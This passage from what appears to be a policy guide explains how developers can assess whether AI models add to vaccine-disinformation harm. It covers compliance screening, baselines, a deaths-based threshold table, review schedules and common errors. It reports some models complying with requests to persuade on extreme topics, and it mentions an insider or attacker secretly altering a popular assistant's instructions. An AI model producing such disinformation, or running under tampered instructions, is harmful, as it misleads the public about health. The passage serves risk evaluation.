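A test of whether the model complies takes few enough resources to run on every release. It should include indirect requests and requests for misleading articles made up only of accurate facts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such results are useful for screening for weak safeguards, but they don't show that anyone was persuaded.

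The best practical outcome for the main test is undecided people's intention to vaccinate a few days after exposure, as in the trial outlined earlier for the twenty posts. A recently introduced vaccine would be a more informative subject than the measles vaccine. Researchers should test posts and conversations separately and, where possible, also record an action, such as opening a link to book an appointment.

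### What comparison to use

The companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in about 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do.

These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose that posts written by people lower intentions by 1 point, posts by the best downloadable model by 1.4 points, and posts by the new model by 1.5 points. Generative AI has then added 0.5 points to the effect of human-written posts, but the new release accounts for only 0.1 of those points.

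The 0.1-point increase is the right figure for deciding on this release. But if developers report only the increase from each release, ten releases in a row could each add a negligible 0.1 points and together add a whole point. Developers should therefore report both the increase and the total, and use the same human-written posts every time.

### What result should trigger action

No persuasion score can be a sensible trigger on its own, because the harm also depends on the size of the audience. A team can instead work backwards from a number of deaths:

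people exposed = deaths ÷ (added fall in intention × share that becomes behaviour × deaths per missed vaccination)

The table uses 2,000 deaths and assumes that half the change in intention becomes behaviour. The falls in intention are illustrative because no published study has measured how much a hostile chatbot lowers intention.

| Added fall in intention | Deaths per 100,000 missed vaccinations | People who would have to be exposed |
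|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points, from a post | 54 (February to August 2021) | 1.5 billion |
| 10 points, from a conversation | 54 | 74 million |
| 10 points, from a conversation | 464 (including later waves) | 8.6 million |

The required audience for posts is several times the population of the United States. For conversations at the 2021 death rate, it is about the number of American adults who now use AI for health information at least monthly (29% of 260 million, or 75 million). A campaigner with a new chatbot is very unlikely to reach that many people, but a widely used assistant could if an insider or an attacker secretly changed its instructions. Protecting those instructions may therefore prevent more harm than training the model to refuse requests for posts.

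The team should decide how it will respond to different results before it sees them. If the new model is no more persuasive than existing tools, and the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters, publishing the result is enough. If the model is clearly more persuasive, the developer should strengthen its safeguards on health topics and watch for health disinformation campaigns that use the model. Delaying the release or withholding the weights would be justified if an effect at the upper end of the measured range, across a plausible audience, could cause severe harm that the developer's safeguards would not prevent.

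Under this approach, the twenty posts in the opening example are not enough on their own to justify a delay, but they do justify recording the failure, checking whether other models write equally persuasive posts, and fixing the safeguard if that can be done without blocking ordinary questions.

### How often to revise the assessment

Compliance can change with any update, so developers should run the screening test on every release. A persuasion trial with thousands of participants is too slow for that. A yearly trial is more realistic, with an extra one when a developer changes its training in a way likely to affect persuasion. This would match the schedule of existing policy reviews. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have committed to at least one review a year, and the EU code requires one every 12 months, or sooner if a developer has reason to think its framework no longer works.

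Some events should prompt a new estimate immediately:

- A new pandemic begins, or a government prepares to introduce a new vaccine to most of its population.
- Investigators find an AI-run health campaign with a large audience of real people.
- A major platform stops limiting false health claims.
- A trial measures the effect of AI-written claims on actual vaccination.

In the first case, the team should replace the death rate as soon as doctors have a reasonable estimate for the new disease. It can keep the rest of the calculation, so the revision might take a day instead of months.

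### Common errors

Several mistakes appear repeatedly in discussions of this risk, and most of them make the harm look larger than the evidence supports.

- Treating refusal rates as harm. A model can write every false article requested and add no deaths if nobody reads them.
- Citing all deaths among unvaccinated people as the effect of misinformation. The estimate of 232,000 preventable US deaths is easy to misuse in this way.
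- Using the effect of all vaccine-sceptical content as the effect of disinformation. On Facebook this raises the estimate 46-fold.

- Comparing the average outcome of one risk with the worst case of another. Either comparison can be useful, but both risks need the same treatment.
- Taking a place on a regulator's list as evidence of size. The EU code requires developers to assess manipulation, but that requirement says nothing about how many people it has harmed.
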